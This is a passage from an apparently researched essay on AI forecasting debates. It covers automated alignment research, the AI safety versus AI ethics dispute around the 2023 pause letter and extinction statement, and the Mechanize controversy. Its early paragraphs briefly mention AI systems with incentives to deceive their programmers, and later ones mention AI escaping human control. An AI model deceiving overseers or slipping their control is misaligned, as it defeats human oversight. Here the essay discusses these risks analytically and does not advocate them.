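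Soares and Fallenstein had already considered delegating safety research to AI systems in 2014. They thought an AI system with poor vision could safely work on computer vision, because it would have an incentive to improve its vision, but a system with an incentive to deceive its programmers could not safely work on removing that incentive. They accepted that early advanced systems might do some of the research, but only if people could trust the results. They chose their research problems partly because they thought people had to solve them first.

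The essays at the 2026 summit were divided on much the same point. Some treated automated alignment research as a workable strategy, while others questioned how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. Attendees also disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought researchers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour produced by reinforcement learning, and others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable ones. Those who think the behaviour has largely been dealt with have much better reason to let AI do the research.

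OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to automate alignment research. In 2023 it set up a team, called Superalignment, to solve alignment within four years, largely by building an AI that could do the research. It disbanded the team in 2024 after both leaders left, and one of them, Jan Leike, said that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. The attempt is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can do alignment research, but it shows that a company can expect powerful AI soon, announce a plan based on that timeline, and still not give the plan enough resources.

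## AI safety and AI ethics: the argument over present and future harms

The AI safety and AI ethics communities disagree about which harms deserve attention, whereas MIRI and its critics both feared losing control of AI and disagreed about how to prevent it. For years, people described the divide between safety and ethics as a difference in time horizon, with safety researchers working on "long-term" issues and ethics researchers on "near-term" ones. If that description had been accurate, the two communities should have drawn closer after 2022, when the predicted arrival of AGI moved sharply earlier. Instead, they had their most public argument yet in the spring of 2023.

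### What "near-term" and "long-term" concealed

In a 2017 career guide, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues as those that society was already grappling with, and long-term issues as those that arise only with much more advanced AI, or matter far more then. The next year Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, called researchers who wanted to concentrate on existing AI "presentists" and those who cared more about radically transformative AI "futurists". Prunkl and Whittlestone recount that the two camps were already hostile to each other. Some presentists called long-term worries a distraction from real problems, and some futurists thought their own problems dwarfed all the others.

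Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge wrote in 2019 of "two seemingly separate communities", one focused on near-term challenges and the other on long-term ones, and argued for bridging them. They stressed the continuities between the two kinds of work, including path dependence, which means that decisions about a technology now can limit the choices available later. If governments learn to audit hiring software, for example, they will have inspectors and legal powers ready when they need to audit something more dangerous. But their definitions show how much the labels mixed timing with certainty. They described near-term challenges as immediate and involving fairly clear players, and long-term ones as less certain, although an immediate problem can be very unclear.

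Prunkl and Whittlestone treated the four things they found behind the labels as separate choices, each a matter of degree:

| Choice | "Near-term" end | "Long-term" end |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Systems that exist now | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects far in the future |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems | Speculative ones |
| Extremity | Harms of any size | Mainly very large harms |

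A researcher's concerns can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. Software that wrongly denies people credit exists now, but the inequality it causes could last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such lasting effects of ordinary AI, possibly because everyone was sorting problems into two categories, near-term and long-term. AGI in 2030 would be the opposite case, a very advanced system with effects only a few years away.

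Prunkl and Whittlestone also asked why people choose different priorities. Some reasons are moral, such as a belief that we owe more to people alive today, or that the worst off should come first. Someone who holds the second belief will probably work on AI and social justice whatever the forecasts are. Other reasons are empirical, such as different views on how fast AI will progress and whether anyone can usefully work on a distant problem. In 2020, much of the disagreement about advanced AI seemed to them to come from different views on whether large advances were possible any time soon. This is close to the timeline explanation, and it implies that rapid progress should have settled much of the disagreement.

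Rapid progress has made the labels "near-term" and "long-term" obsolete. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) proposed abandoning them because timelines that ran to decades in 2020 were now often down to single-digit years. He thought it confusing to call something "long-term" if many leading experts expect that it may happen this decade. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) also objected to "near-term", because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future. The word can also make people who work on these problems sound short-sighted. "Safety" is no better a label if it refers only to extinction, because biased policing software is a safety problem for the people it affects.

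### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, but also Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI's abilities, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. They asked whether to let machines flood us with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to develop minds that might eventually replace us, and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". They called for new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. They gave no date for AGI, but wrote that AI was already becoming competitive with humans at general tasks.

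The letter supported its opening claim that such systems pose profound risks by citing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The title refers to language models that produce fluent text without understanding it. Gebru and Mitchell had lost their jobs at Google after a dispute over the paper, and Gebru had since founded the DAIR Institute to study AI's harms.

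The four replied on 31 March. According to DPTribune's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, and that a fantasy of utopia or apocalypse was a dangerous distraction. They wanted attention on companies that were exploiting workers, centralising power and increasing inequality. The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that harms follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems, so regulation should concentrate on transparency, accountability and labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some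 of us don't have".

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, objected for a reason that fits neither camp. She had argued that existing AI could worsen existential risks by influencing decisions about climate change or nuclear war, and said that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to do so. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing people means only that they support the sentence in question, not the whole letter.

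The signatories were less united than the argument suggested. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of MIT questioned 37 of them and reported the answers in Communications of the ACM. Many neither expected nor wanted a pause, and existential risk was not their main concern. They worried about misinformation, the speed of job losses and the power of a few technology companies, and some mentioned the working conditions of people who label training data. These are all standard subjects in AI ethics. Thirty-seven volunteers cannot represent tens of thousands of signatories, but their answers show that some people signed for much the same reasons that others objected.

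The next statement was much narrower. On 30 May, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement included no other harm from AI, no date and no particular policy.

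*Nature*'s editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* responded in June. Neither of its main arguments depends on a date, although the headline presents the dispute as one about time. The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to build one, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that this image lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told *Nature* that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

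Kak was describing boundary-work in nearly the same words as Gieryn. *Nature*'s editors also did boundary-work when they contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with serious discussion of actual risks. Both sides were trying to control who counted as serious, and an influential journal had at least as much power over that as an open letter did.

### Which of the critics' arguments depend on a forecast

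Ethics researchers begin with people whom AI is already harming. Faulty or biased systems affect who gets a job, a loan or bail, and they often harm the people least able to contest the result. Bristow and colleagues describe the values behind this work as egalitarian or prioritarian, meaning that it gives extra weight to the worst off, while safety research mostly aims to protect the greatest number. This moral priority doesn't depend on a forecast, because a person could expect AGI next year and still think that we owe help first to those suffering injustice now.

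Arguments for focusing on AI's present harms often include a claim about urgency, which depends on a forecast. On the day the extinction statement was released, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan guessed in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that most signatories thought runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would take a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. If so, they argued, we should give priority to harms that we can reduce today. This argument works well against someone who expects AGI in 2080 but poorly if they expect it in 2030.

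Lazar and colleagues responded to this by arguing that if the executives really believed their current or next systems might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. Shorter timelines make this challenge harder to answer. An executive can reply that competitors would carry on, but then the public has to trust the judgment of someone building the thing they fear.

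Many of the critics consider their argument about power the most important. Lazar and colleagues thought that the greatest risks from technology had come from people who used it to accumulate wealth and control, and that the industry leaders who signed the statement were in the best position to do so again. Rules aimed at future rogue systems could entrench the existing companies. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that corporate labs were using pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Critics could also point to the Musk Foundation's donation of about €3.5 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, reported in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

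This argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If anything, it is stronger on short timelines, because a company that controlled AGI would have far more power than one that sells chatbots. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* treats AI as a fight about power and tells campaigners to start from people's lived experience with it, which requires no forecast. But the argument is about who should manage the danger, and doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. It also fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter, which asked the leading companies to stop their most valuable work. Tegmark said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

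The *Stochastic Parrots* researchers also criticised longtermism. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they associated the institute with a vision in which people become enhanced "posthumans", colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Part of the objection is that if trillions of possible people count as much as the living, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs any injustice happening today. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) similarly complains that misinformation, lost creative work and threats to privacy look inconsequential beside human annihilation.

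This is a disagreement about values, and no forecast will resolve it. Some critics go further and trace the whole safety agenda to a group of ideologies rooted in eugenics. Bristow and colleagues report the reply that this account conflates quite different ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. Critics also sometimes describe longtermism unfairly. A caption in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* says longtermists think we must do whatever is necessary to achieve a techno-utopia, but many longtermists hold a much milder view.

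Critics also object to AGI as a goal. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have argued that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but not one that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can say what passing the test would mean. Mitchell similarly complained that the pause letter left unclear which systems would count as "more powerful than GPT-4". The 69-year gap between two similar milestones in the AI Impacts survey shows that vague definitions are a serious problem for forecasters. As AI takes over more kinds of work, though, its effects will matter whether or not anyone agrees to call it AGI. Lazar and colleagues asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wants such systems, a question that better definitions would not answer.

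The argument that the future is too uncertain to plan for is the most sensitive to timelines. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues for staying with present harms because unknowns grow exponentially as forecasts reach further ahead. That may be true, but it becomes a weaker reason for delay as advanced AI gets closer. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* ties its position to timing more openly. It says policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent risks "for the time being", but warns that the existential threat will need attention as AI nears human abilities. Someone who holds this view should change priorities when their timeline shortens, as Ben did in the second row of the first section's table.

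### The reply that existential risk threatens people alive today

If timelines are short, the safety community can answer the attack on longtermism without appealing to the interests of unborn people. In the first section, Ada estimated a 50% chance of AGI within twenty years and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it comes. If that catastrophe would kill everyone, each person now alive has a 5% risk of dying in it, which is an expected loss of 400 million lives out of eight billion. If AGI were 150 years away, almost all of its victims would be people who do not exist yet, and the case for acting now would depend on how much we owe them. The forecast therefore affects which moral beliefs a person needs in order to be worried, as well as how worried they should be.

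People with egalitarian values have reason to accept this, since the poor would die in such a catastrophe along with everyone else. Huw Price, a philosopher who had signed the pause letter, used the same number of living people in his reply to *Nature*. Price (2024) argued in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could destroy the space shuttle *Challenger*, but their managers overruled them and seven people died. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price suggested its standards as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a danger to everyone alive. Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger from AI needs to be extremely confident that it is small.

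The obvious objection is that a frightening enough story could then block almost anything. Price accepts that this is a problem in general but thinks it irrelevant here, because many of AI's leading scientists give probabilities that are far from tiny. His argument is convincing as a defense of treating the risk as a legitimate concern, and it shows why *Nature* was wrong to tell people to stop talking about it. It does less to show how much money or attention the risk should get. It also relies on expert opinion, and Kak's complaint was about how people decide who the experts are.

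Critics have mostly answered by rejecting the forecast or the danger. Bristow and colleagues call the probability of uncontrollable AI arguably one of the root differences between the sides. Safety researchers think such systems will eventually be possible, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Critics also say that no evidence supports the probabilities people quote. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) challenged two prominent predictions of disaster within a decade by questioning each step from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. The appeal to the interests of people now alive depends on every one of those steps.

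Lazar and colleagues reply that, even if AGI is close, malicious or reckless people using AI will be able to cause any harm that a rogue AI might, and sooner. They also doubt that institutions unable to deal with today's harms will manage larger ones. Safety researchers could accept both points and still want work on loss of control, because laws against misuse would not restrain a system that no person controls.

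Häggström, another signatory of the pause letter, thinks the dispute depends mainly on whether the risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, a well-known critic of the AI industry, has called it a "ghost story". He writes that moving resources elsewhere makes sense if she is right, but that trying to silence the discussion is a serious mistake if she is wrong. He complains that ethicists rarely explain where the arguments for existential risk go wrong. He also found that the calls to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention.

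Häggström says openly that he sympathises with the safety side. The asymmetry may also exist because safety advocates already have the attention of presidents and newspapers, and so have little need to ask anyone else to be quiet. Bristow and colleagues list ways safety advocates have belittled ethics research without asking for it to stop, such as dismissing its concerns as "pet issues", and note that companies penalised some of the people who raised those concerns.

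### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

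Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
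| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, the drop of 0.42 in the second study. It narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear again in the third and largest study. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

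The experiment is good evidence that a few stories about extinction do not make readers care less about bias or jobs. It is much weaker evidence about the critics' larger complaint, which concerns legislators, funders and editors. Participants could rate both harms nine out of ten, but a committee with one day of hearings has to divide that day between them. Months of alarming coverage may also have effects that five headlines do not. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong forum post, treats the experiment as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

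Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on existential risk from AI*, looked for signs that concern about extinction had drawn attention or resources away from present harms. According to Häggström, the results clearly showed that AI ethics gained substantially during the rest of 2023. But ChatGPT had made the whole subject popular by then, so ethics might have gained even more without the letters. Funding is just as hard to interpret. Humanity AI's $500 million pledge shows that donors did not abandon ethics and the public interest, but safety funding grew much faster, and no one can say how much of that money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

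Some campaigners now think that warning of extinction is a poor way to win public support for preventing it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not produced a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If they are right, campaigners worried about extinction have a practical reason to talk about the harms that ethics researchers study.

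### How separate the communities are

Roytburg and Miller's study of conference papers is the largest attempt to measure the divide. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check whether each matching paper belonged. A paper with only safety terms counted as pure safety, one with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and anything else as mixed. They scored authors in a similar way and linked co-authors in a network. Of the 20,690 authors, they kept only the 4,564 with at least two relevant papers, because the full network would have been too sparse to analyse.

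Of the links between collaborators, 83.1% joined people in the same community. About half would have done so if these people had chosen collaborators without regard to community. Roytburg and Miller confirmed by random reshuffling that chance does not explain the difference.

However, 51% of those 4,564 authors had a mixed record, with terms from both fields in their papers. The published figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) combine to exactly 83.1% only if every link joins people from those two groups. The calculation therefore appears to have either assigned the mixed authors to a side or left them out. If so, we can learn little from the 83.1% figure about the half of active researchers whose work touches on both subjects.

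Their other measures show a milder separation. 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were connected within five steps in the network, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the communities is fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was 52.9% with random labels, so most of this fragility comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general.

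Co-authorship also misses people who read and cite one another but don't write together. The study leaves out preprints, journals and company reports, where much influential safety work appears. Its safety terms can also include security researchers who have no view about extinction. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the fields overlap in subject matter. That is plausible, but the study has no data on what the researchers believe.

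### Did shorter timelines bring them together?

Roytburg and Miller's study covers 2020 to 2025, when forecasts shortened most, but it pools the years, so it cannot show whether the gap narrowed. The only change over time it reports is in the number of papers on either subject, which rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Someone could use the published data to repeat the calculation for each year.

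The other evidence does not suggest much convergence. The complaints about distraction surged in 2023, just as many forecasters were moving to earlier dates. In *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues still described safety and ethics as two dominant and divisive camps. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which exists partly to bring the two camps together. Even in this sample, technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less, and to collaborate less across disciplines, than others did. This supports the explanation that differing standards of evidence divide researchers. The gap may well be wider among people who would never attend a shared conference.

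Forecasts shortened on Metaculus and in the safety community, but many ethics researchers regarded those forecasts as hype and may not have changed their own. If they didn't, they had no reason to change their priorities, so we can't conclude that timelines never mattered. A proper test would follow ethics researchers who came to expect AGI soon and see whether their priorities changed. Without such a test, the best evidence is the reasons ethics researchers gave in 2023. Only some of those reasons concerned urgency, and their objections to corporate power and longtermism would have been just as strong if AGI were five years away.

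People who disagree about whether to focus on present or future harms can still support many of the same policies. The pause letter and the reply to it both supported watermarking. Bristow and colleagues find that the safety and ethics communities both want stronger regulation, think technology companies take responsibility too lightly, and worry that design flaws will become harder to reverse. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 *Time* article, Brauner and Chan argue for cooperation on the grounds that addressing AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction. But some policies set the two communities' goals against each other. Restricting the most advanced AI to a few licensed companies might make a race less likely, but it would also concentrate power, which worries ethics researchers.

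Roytburg and Miller also propose a single test of whether a model resists attempts to make it misbehave and treats different groups fairly. They suggest that safety researchers' techniques for examining a model's internal workings could help ethics researchers audit it for bias. Ethics researchers know how to involve the people a system will affect, which could help safety researchers decide whose values an "aligned" system should follow. Roytburg and Miller would also like conferences to hold sessions that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. They presented their study at IASEAI's second conference, whose call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

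## Epoch AI and Mechanize: when forecasters trusted by the safety community chose to speed up automation

In April 2025 the safety community argued bitterly with Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had started Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. The three had previously worked at Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, where the safety community's donors had helped pay their salaries. Unlike many of the ethics researchers who attacked the pause letter, they took AGI seriously and expected it to transform the economy. But Erdil expected it much later than most safety researchers did, and all three doubted that it would be very dangerous.

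### Epoch AI and its donors

Epoch studies how much computing power, data and money go into AI models, and tests what they can do. In an early report to the effective altruism community, Epoch wrote that it had started in April 2022 and wanted to "enable better governance" of the economic change that AI would bring. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists its first grant to Epoch, $1.96 million in June 2022, under potential risks from advanced AI. By the end of April 2025, Open Philanthropy had given nearly $22 million, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*. Jaan Tallinn, who had also helped pay for the conference behind the 2015 open letter, gave another $600,000.

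People who disagreed about AI could all use Epoch's figures. Epoch doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and it looks for partners who will let it keep full editorial control. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, has pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, another well-known argument for short timelines, relied heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagreed with both.

Epoch now describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good, and says its staff are split. It has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as well as for governments. Some of its supporters had assumed that a group with safety donors shared the donors' aims. They had already become uneasy in January 2025, when they learned that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. That complaint was about Epoch's ties to an AI company, not about anyone's forecast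 of when advanced AI would arrive.

### The launch and the accusations

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announced in *Mechanize, Inc* on 17 April 2025 that they would build simulated workplaces in which AI agents could learn to do people's jobs. They started with software because code is easy to grade. Each training environment gives an agent an instruction and a working codebase, and a grader then judges the result (Dina, 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*). The founders put the potential market at $60 trillion a year, roughly what the world's workers earn. Besiroglu said at an event in San Francisco that they wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible" (Tech Newsday, 2025, *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*, citing the *New York Times*).

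Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied to Besiroglu's announcement with "You are a traitor". Another critic saw the launch as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been helping companies build more capable AI. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* quotes one of Epoch's directors, who wrote sarcastically that a "comms crisis" was just what they had wanted for their birthday.

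Some critics accused the founders of taking money meant for AI safety and using what they had learned to work against it. Barnett answered that Mechanize was a separate company with separate investors, and that it did not plan to make meaningful use of the benchmarks, datasets or tools he and his colleagues had developed in earlier jobs. One critic thought the word "meaningful" could still allow a lot of reuse. Barnett also rejected the idea that taking a salary from a donor's grant obliges someone to share the donor's opinions for life. That reply does not address a more careful version of the charge, which is that researchers might owe their funders a waiting period before working against them, much as some government officials have to wait before joining an industry they used to oversee.

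There is little evidence of a broken agreement. Open Philanthropy paid for research on AI trends and received it, and a commenter who looked into the charge of betrayal had seen no convincing evidence of a specific promise. Barnett had argued publicly against slowing AI for more than two years, so he is unlikely to have deceived anyone about his views. The charge is more plausible against Besiroglu, because he co-founded Epoch and shared responsibility for how it presented itself to donors. But safety money had helped build AI companies long before 2025. Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI in 2017, though it hoped to make OpenAI safer, and the founders of Mechanize did not offer to do that for any company.

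Critics also worried about how the launch would affect future grants. A funder that wants honest forecasts should support people with a range of views, but some of those people may later use their expertise to speed up AI. If funders respond by supporting only forecasters who already agree with them, the forecasts will be less trustworthy, even if the founders did nothing wrong.

### What the founders believed about timing

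The founders disagreed about timelines. In March 2025, three weeks before the launch, Epoch released a podcast episode, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (Erdil and Barnett, 2025), in which the two debated the question. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Erdil thought AI would take another 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. They disagreed about whether the ability to act independently over long periods is much harder to build than specialised intelligence.

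On the day of the launch, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had invested in Mechanize, released an interview with Besiroglu and Erdil on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025). The episode's description says they had "2045+ timelines" and found an intelligence explosion implausible. An intelligence explosion is a rapid feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI. They still expected the economy to eventually double every year or two. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

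This forecast also shaped the business. Barnett and colleagues bet that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary work rather than from "geniuses in a data center", a phrase popularized by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. If they are right, AI will spread through the economy one job at a time, and institutions will have years to adjust.

Few critics disputed the dates, and one person who shared the podcast episode before the launch broadly agreed with Erdil's timeline. One critic used the long timeline against the founders, arguing that if they were worried progress would stall, they could have waited to see whether it did before trying to speed it up.

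### What they believed about danger

The critics put more effort into conditional risk. Barnett doubts that one AI will be strong enough to take over the world by surprise. He also thinks people will be able to supervise systems somewhat smarter than themselves, because checking work is usually easier than doing it, and that each system they align can help align a smarter one. A critic replied that researchers had already tested a chain of this kind, with weaker models supervising stronger ones, and found that it helped with chess puzzles but not with training a chatbot to give better answers. That result is a good reason to doubt that the method works automatically, but it doesn't show that it can't be made to work.

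In November 2025 the founders replied to their critics at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They complained that the safety community had "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that united it. They also thought its predictions were too hard to test. A reader objected that they were refusing to count any evidence except experiments, which returned to the earlier dispute over standards of evidence.

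### What they valued

Barnett's moral case begins with people who are alive now. Advanced AI could speed up medical research, so any delay will mean deaths it might have prevented. In their launch statement, the founders promised "vast abundance" and much higher standards of living, which they wanted to bring about "as soon as possible". People who are old, ill or poor have the most to lose from waiting, so the argument has some merit even if the founders also stand to get rich.

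Sevilla stayed at Epoch but also favoured faster progress, partly for the sake of his family and friends. He would not wait 100 years to cut the risk that AI turns out badly for the world from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knows would be dead by then. He would seriously consider waiting if it cut the risk a hundredfold.

The case for waiting depends heavily on whom he counts. Suppose a bad outcome would kill everyone, and a good one would save everyone now alive from disease and old age. Waiting until the risk fell by 14 percentage points would save an expected 1.1 billion or so of today's eight billion people, but almost all eight billion would die during the wait. For someone who also counts eight trillion future people, the same reduction would save about 1.1 trillion expected lives, so that person should clearly wait.

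The delays people propose are shorter than a century, however. About 60 million people die each year, so on these assumptions a five-year delay would lead to at most about 300 million more deaths, or just under 4% of everyone alive. A delay that reduced the risk of extinction by more than four percentage points would be worthwhile even to someone who cared only about people alive today. The founders' moral priority therefore supports acceleration only if the danger is small or a delay would do little to reduce it. Both are factual claims, and the critics disputed them.

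Another of Barnett's arguments, which many people find harder to accept, is that future AI systems will probably have interests that matter morally, and that nobody should discount those interests just because the systems are not biological. He considers human extinction a terrible tragedy, but not the end of everything of value, since a civilisation of AIs could carry on. On this view the far future still matters, but human survival loses most of the astronomical weight that longtermists give it.

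Critics replied that accepting some AI successors does not mean accepting whichever ones a company builds. One added that, even by Barnett's own standards, people should take time to give AI systems a good character before handing the future to them. But Barnett's premise is less unusual than the reaction to it might suggest. In a survey of effective altruists, 22% agreed and 47% disagreed that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital or other nonbiological minds. Among those who considered AI risk a top priority, 37% agreed and 30% disagreed.

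### What cost them trust

Long timelines had not damaged these researchers' standing before 2025. Erdil was the first author of Epoch's main economic model of automation, published that March, and Epoch released an episode about his timeline a week later. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $8.5 million in April, the month Mechanize launched. Barnett reported that a critic had called him a sellout and a traitor, even though his timeline was at least 15 years shorter than Erdil's. If the safety community had excluded people for expecting AGI late, Barnett should have had an easier time than Erdil.

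Doubting the danger had not damaged their standing either. Barnett had published his doubts for years, and safety researchers argued with him about them. The objections became personal when he acted on his views by starting a company. One critic told him that this made it more than an academic disagreement. Several people who disagreed with Barnett still defended him, arguing that a movement devoted to evidence should let its members act on their conclusions.

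Financial interest could make the founders' views harder to give up, though it does not explain where those views came from, since at least Barnett's were public before the company existed. One commenter worried that optimists about AI can easily find investments that pay only while they remain optimists. Dina reported that investors had valued Mechanize at $500 million, and that Google was in talks in August 2026 to pay more than $1.5 billion to hire some of its roughly 35 people and license its technology. The Chinese news site Sina, in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), reported in September that Google had completed the deal and that Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August.

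The deal supports one of the critics' factual objections from 2025, that nobody could automate ordinary jobs without also helping AI companies automate AI research. Mechanize began with programming, which is a large part of AI research, and a leading AI company wanted Mechanize's staff to improve its models. The deal also counts against the view that Mechanize was too small to worry about, though nobody knows how much the company has sped up progress.

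Epoch recovered quickly. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million, more than the funder had given it in total up to the month Mechanize launched. Erdil also kept his legitimacy, since people can think someone's work is harmful and still want to hear his forecast. That autumn Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, advertised a panel on the intelligence explosion with Erdil, Sevilla, Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

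### The debate of November 2026

Erdil was working at Google DeepMind by the time he debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on 27 November. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. That is at least five years earlier than the "2045+" given in the 2025 interview and much sooner than the 30 to 35 years given on Epoch's podcast, though the milestones may not match exactly. Patel's own forecast had shortened even more.

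Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel put Erdil's estimate at around 20%, and Erdil himself said 10–20% over three years, while Kokotajlo thought the probability was above 50%. Their central disagreement was about the likelihood of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems find ways to use a fixed stock of computer chips so much more efficiently that they make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil said the evidence was "not sufficient to give high credence to that". Kokotajlo thought companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research during 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot.

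Erdil argues for long timelines in this debate, but his forecast would have seemed alarming a decade earlier. In 2016, Karnofsky considered a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years enough reason to act. Erdil now puts the chance of a more extreme event within about three years at up to 20%.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on much more than Patel had expected. Both thought the situation was serious enough that society needs a plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty. This fits the prediction that shorter timelines lead people to agree more, at least for one pair of researchers. But Erdil still thought it was too early to pause AI development, while Kokotajlo thought people would probably lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially.

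The gap between 20% and just over 50% is too small to explain that difference on its own. Someone who gave AI a 20% chance of surpassing every expert by 2029, and thought it would then probably escape human control, would have a strong reason to slow down now. The men also disagreed about how AIs that far outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and about how reassuring it is that current models mostly seem nice.

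## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: two forecasts and two research programmes

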